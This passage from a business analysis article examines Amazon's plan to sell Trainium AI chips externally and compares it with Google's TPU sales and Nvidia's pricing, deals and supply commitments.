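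Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to 71% or 72% in the following quarter. That alone is weak evidence of a price war, since expensive memory or the early costs of a new product would also lower the margin.

### Amazon is also one of Nvidia's big customers

TMTPost's *黄仁勋现身GTC时，阿莫迪的“扫黄联盟”又出狠招* reports that Amazon announced in August its plan for two million extra GPUs in 2027 and 2028, before Garman mentioned them at re:Invent in December.

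SemiAnalysis estimates that the older GB200 costs $53,000. At that price, two million GPUs would cost $106 billion, or $53 billion a year over two years, which is about 12% of Nvidia's current data-centre run rate. Amazon would take in $4.5 billion by selling 100,000 Trainium chips at $45,000 each, less than a tenth of that yearly amount. Newer GPUs will probably cost more than the GB200, which would widen the difference.

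AWS keeps buying GPUs because its customers ask for them. Haranas reports that Garman said many prefer to run Nvidia's chips alongside the data and software they already have in AWS. At the same event, AWS began renting out Vera Rubin and advertised it as having 2.5 times the inference performance of the GB300 version.

In June, Ron Diamant, Trainium's chief architect, told Erlichman, "We're not trying to replace Nvidia," and said he expected Amazon to offer both companies' chips "for many years to come." A cloud company has good reason to say this, since it earns rent on either chip. A salesperson trying to place a Trainium rack in another company's building might not agree, because space and power there are limited and the rack may well take the place of a rack of GPUs.

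#### Does the NVLink Fusion plan still stand?

NVLink connects the 72 GPUs in one of Nvidia's large systems so that they work as a single machine. Nvidia's NVLink Fusion programme lets other companies build the same connection into their own chips. Amazon said in December 2025 that it was designing Trainium4 to support NVLink Fusion, so that its servers and Nvidia's could share a rack design.

Amazon does not appear to have withdrawn its plan to support NVLink Fusion in Trainium4, but it has not emphasized it lately. In the remarks on Trainium4 that Haranas quotes from the December 2026 keynote, Garman covered speed, memory, power efficiency and timing, but did not mention NVLink Fusion. He spent only a few sentences on the chip, so the omission is weak evidence that the plan has changed. A buyer who cares about the feature should ask Amazon to confirm it in writing.

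Using Nvidia's technology in Trainium4 could matter a good deal for external sales, because a company that had already built its data centre around Nvidia's racks might be able to add the chips without redesigning the power and cooling. Nvidia would presumably earn a small share of the sale of each chip that used its technology. But Amazon would depend on a rival for part of its product, which may be a reason to develop its own switches for Trainium4 as well.

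### How has Nvidia answered custom chips?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, heard the price argument for custom chips long before Amazon planned to sell any. TMTPost retells an episode from *The AGI Chronicles*, by the New York Times reporter Kevin Roose. In May 2022, Tom Brown of Anthropic showed Huang a spreadsheet to argue that a dollar bought more computing with Google's TPUs than with Nvidia's GPUs, and asked for a discount. According to the book, Huang was irritated and mocked Brown as a bookkeeper. Nvidia denies the insult but has not disputed the rest. Anthropic asked Amazon for access to Trainium the same year.

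In public, Nvidia has been more polite. In November 2025, when news about TPU sales was worrying its investors, it posted on X that it was delighted by Google's success and still supplied Google. It also called itself "a generation ahead of the industry" and said that only its platform ran every AI model. The claim about running every model is more useful to buyers, because a company that doesn't know which models it will run in three years takes a smaller risk with a GPU.

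Kerravala (2026) similarly argues in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that chips were never Nvidia's main protection, and that rivals would have to match the systems, software and supply chain built around them. Huang resigned on 12 November and returned on the 23rd. While he was away, Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, ran the company and told investors that the roadmap and supply agreements had not changed.

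Nvidia's most substantial responses have been deals. In August 2026 it agreed to provide more than $100 billion in credit support for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio that will use only Nvidia's chips (Parekh, 2026, *Google's TPU Moment, with OpenAI, Oracle & Anthropic*). It has also invested tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI, and in late 2025 it announced an investment of up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

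Credit support can work like a discount. Suppose a laboratory borrows $100 billion for five years, and Nvidia's backing lowers its interest rate from 12% to 5% (both rates are invented). Its repayments fall by about $4.6 billion a year. Nvidia's list prices stay the same, so no other customer can point to a lower price and demand the same terms. But Nvidia takes on a large risk, because it may have to pay if the project fails. Amazon could do the same, but it would be relying on its own balance sheet when its free cash flow is already negative.

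Nvidia has also agreed to buy the model-hosting company Hugging Face, which has worked with AWS on tools for running open models on Trainium. Closing such a popular site to rival chips would anger developers and gain Nvidia little. But Nvidia could reduce the number of engineers working on Trainium support, and Amazon may then have to do more of that work itself.

### Google went first

Google's sale of its TPU chips is the closest precedent for Amazon's plan. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced the external supply of TPUs in April 2026, but TMTPost cites foreign press reports that Google had begun selling them directly in 2025. Both dates could be right if Google made a few individual deals before announcing a wider programme.

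By early December the known arrangements looked like this:

| Company | Arrangement | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fluidstack, a specialist AI cloud company | Runs TPUs in its own data centres | Already in use |
| Anthropic | Leases TPU systems through Broadcom, the chip company that helps Google design them | Five gigawatts of new TPU capacity starts to arrive in 2027 |
| Oracle | Buys TPUs and will rent them out through its own cloud | From 2027 |
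| Crux AI, an infrastructure company backed by the investment firm Blackstone | Will offer TPU systems to its customers | Announced in 2026 |
| OpenAI | Plans to buy TPUs | Reported in October 2026, terms undisclosed |

Anthropic's contracts are by far the largest with published figures. Parekh takes the figures from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, which shows $161.2 billion of five-year leases through Broadcom. Anthropic has also committed $114.5 billion to Google Cloud, some of it for TPUs, and expects to spend another $125 billion to $150 billion on TPU computing between 2028 and 2031. Together these come to at least $400 billion, about half of Anthropic's planned spending on computing, although some of the $400 billion may pay for things other than TPUs.

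The Oracle deal is smaller, as far as is publicly known, but more surprising. *'The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute'* (Hale, 2026) describes it as the first time a rival cloud will offer TPUs. Google seems to want more such outlets. *Google reportedly ramps up TPU push to court Nvidia-backed cloud providers* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that Google was approaching cloud companies Nvidia had helped finance. On 1 December, Google's head of AI infrastructure, Amin Vahdat, said he expected more partners to sell the chips, according to *谷歌基础设施负责人：公司预计将建立更多合作伙伴关系来销售其TPU芯片* (Eastmoney, 2026).

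#### How much has Google earned from it?

Google has not published a figure for TPU sales. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Google called TPU systems "a meaningful contributor" to Google Cloud's growth in the third quarter of 2026. Companies normally record hardware revenue on delivery, so some buyers had probably received their machines by the end of September.

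The other numbers put a rough upper limit on revenue from TPU systems. Google Cloud's quarterly sales rose by $15.5 billion in a year, to $30.7 billion, and its chief executive, Thomas Kurian, said that Google Cloud Platform, its main rental business, contributed most to the growth. If Google counts TPU systems separately from that business and sold almost none a year earlier, they brought in less than half of the increase, or under $7.8 billion, and possibly far less. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about 14 times that upper limit in a quarter that ended less than four weeks later.

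Google's parent company, Alphabet, has the same cash problem as Amazon despite its outside chip sales. Its capital spending more than doubled to $51.4 billion in the quarter, and its free cash flow was negative. Its shares fell by nearly 12% the next day, even though cloud sales had doubled.

### What can Amazon expect from Google's experience?

Google sells complete systems, as Amazon is expected to, and Kurian said the price covers "much more than just a chip." He also said Google has more than 100 significant TPU customers and that they start by renting TPUs in its cloud. If Amazon follows the same path, its first outside buyers will be companies that already use Trainium through AWS.

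Amazon's external chip sales may take a while to become large. If Google began selling TPUs directly in 2025, it took between nine and 21 months to reach the quarter it called meaningful. If Amazon starts in late 2027 and takes as long, it would reach that point in the second half of 2028 or well into 2029. Even then, investors may not learn how large the sales are, because Amazon could describe them without giving a number, as Google does.

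Amazon might also lease some of its systems. Broadcom's leases give Anthropic five years to pay, and similar terms would suit other customers that want control of the machines but can't afford to buy them outright. Someone has to finance the hardware until the rent comes in, and if Amazon did that itself, it would lose the quick cash that makes a sale attractive.

The two cases differ in several ways that mostly favour Google:

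- **Partners.** Broadcom, Oracle and Crux AI all help to get TPUs to customers, and Google can leave some of the financing, installation and support to them. Amazon has named no company that will do this for Trainium.
- **Competition with the buyer.** AWS had sales of $46.0 billion in the third quarter, half as much again as Google Cloud. A smaller cloud company may be more reluctant to buy from AWS than from Google, because the profit would help its biggest rival.
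- **Timing.** By late 2027 Google will have had more than a year of experience with other companies' buildings and technicians. The companies most eager for an alternative to Nvidia may also have signed long TPU contracts by then.

Amazon does have some advantages. Its new software lets developers keep ordinary PyTorch code, and it can study Google's mistakes.

#### Would Trainium take customers from the TPU?

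Amazon may take more business from Google than from Nvidia at first. Most companies that depend on Nvidia's CUDA software will not consider either Trainium or Google's TPU, but companies that already work without CUDA can compare the two chips. This group is small, but it includes the biggest customers for both.

Anthropic is the clearest example. According to TMTPost, its prospectus says that Claude runs on TPUs, Trainium, and Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs, and that Anthropic's software assigns each job to the chip that offers the best value. Anthropic has promised AWS more than $100 billion over ten years, or a little over $10 billion a year, while the Broadcom leases alone average $32 billion a year. If Amazon improved Trainium and offered terms as flexible as Google's, it could win some of Anthropic's uncommitted spending.

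OpenAI is in a similar position, since it will rent Trainium from AWS and plans to buy TPUs. Both labs gain when their suppliers compete, and Google would lose some of its freedom to set prices. Amazon is still catching up, though, and The Information's *Amazon Chases Google’s TPU Momentum With a Fast Inference Chip* calls AWS a "laggard" in AI chips.

### The case that Nvidia should worry

A buyer with a firm quote from Amazon has a stronger position in negotiations with Nvidia, even if it never intends to switch. Trainium could therefore cost Nvidia money without taking any of its sales. A one per cent cut in Nvidia's data-centre prices would cost it about $4.3 billion a year, nearly as much as Amazon would take in by selling 100,000 chips.

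There is some evidence that this works. When OpenAI began to rent TPUs through Google Cloud in 2025, Parekh writes, Nvidia "sprang into action", a new deal followed, and OpenAI said it had no plans to use TPUs. The order of events does not prove that the TPUs caused the deal, but Nvidia had a strong reason to keep such a large customer. Brown apparently got no discount with the spreadsheet in 2022, when Anthropic was tiny and few people thought a leading model could do without Nvidia's chips. Anthropic now plans to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on other companies' chips.

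The TPU also shows how quickly a custom chip can spread once its maker decides to sell it. Within about six months of Pichai's announcement, Google had an agreement with a rival cloud, and OpenAI planned to buy TPUs. Parekh cites one analyst's estimate that TPU sales will reach $138 billion in 2028, almost a third of Nvidia's present data-centre run rate. If Trainium added even a quarter of that, Nvidia would face two large competitors for the same budgets.

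A slowdown would hurt Nvidia more than before because its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter. The new total equals more than three years of its production costs at the October rate. If customers moved to other chips, Nvidia would still owe much of that money, so it would have more reason to cut prices to keep its chips selling.

### The case that it will hardly notice

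On 29 October, Jassy gave the date for external Trainium sales. On 17 November, Nvidia raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 from about 70% to about 75%, according to Kerravala. That fiscal year ends in January 2028, so it includes only the first weeks or months in which Amazon might deliver chips. Still, growth of 75% would add more than $250 billion to Nvidia's annual revenue, and a first year of Trainium sales at $4.5 billion would equal less than 2% of that increase.

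Nvidia has an interest in sounding confident, but its customers' behaviour supports its forecast. Hyperscalers put Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time they needed for the previous generation. Anthropic, which has done more than any other company to help Trainium and the TPU succeed, has also agreed to rent Nvidia GPUs from Elon Musk's company for up to $120.5 billion.

External sales also don't increase the supply of chips by themselves. Suppose TSMC can make 1.5 million Trainium chips for Amazon in 2028 and Amazon sells 100,000 of them. AWS then has 100,000 fewer to install, and if it has the space and the customers, it may install Nvidia's GPUs instead. Nvidia would then sell less to the outside buyers and about that much more to AWS.

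The effect on Nvidia's sales depends on the total number of Trainium chips, wherever they are installed. Amazon already installs at least 1.1 million a year in its own data centres. If each one replaced a $53,000 GPU, Nvidia would lose $58 billion in sales a year, more than ten times what 100,000 external Trainium sales would cost it. The true loss is smaller, because many of those chips are slower than a GPU and Nvidia could not have supplied that many GPUs during a shortage.

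External sales would therefore reduce Nvidia's sales mainly if they led Amazon to order more chips than it could use itself. That might happen if AWS ran short of data center space with power and outside customers had some to spare. But Amazon would need more capacity from TSMC, where Nvidia is also a customer, and Kress says Nvidia's supply agreements run to the end of the decade.
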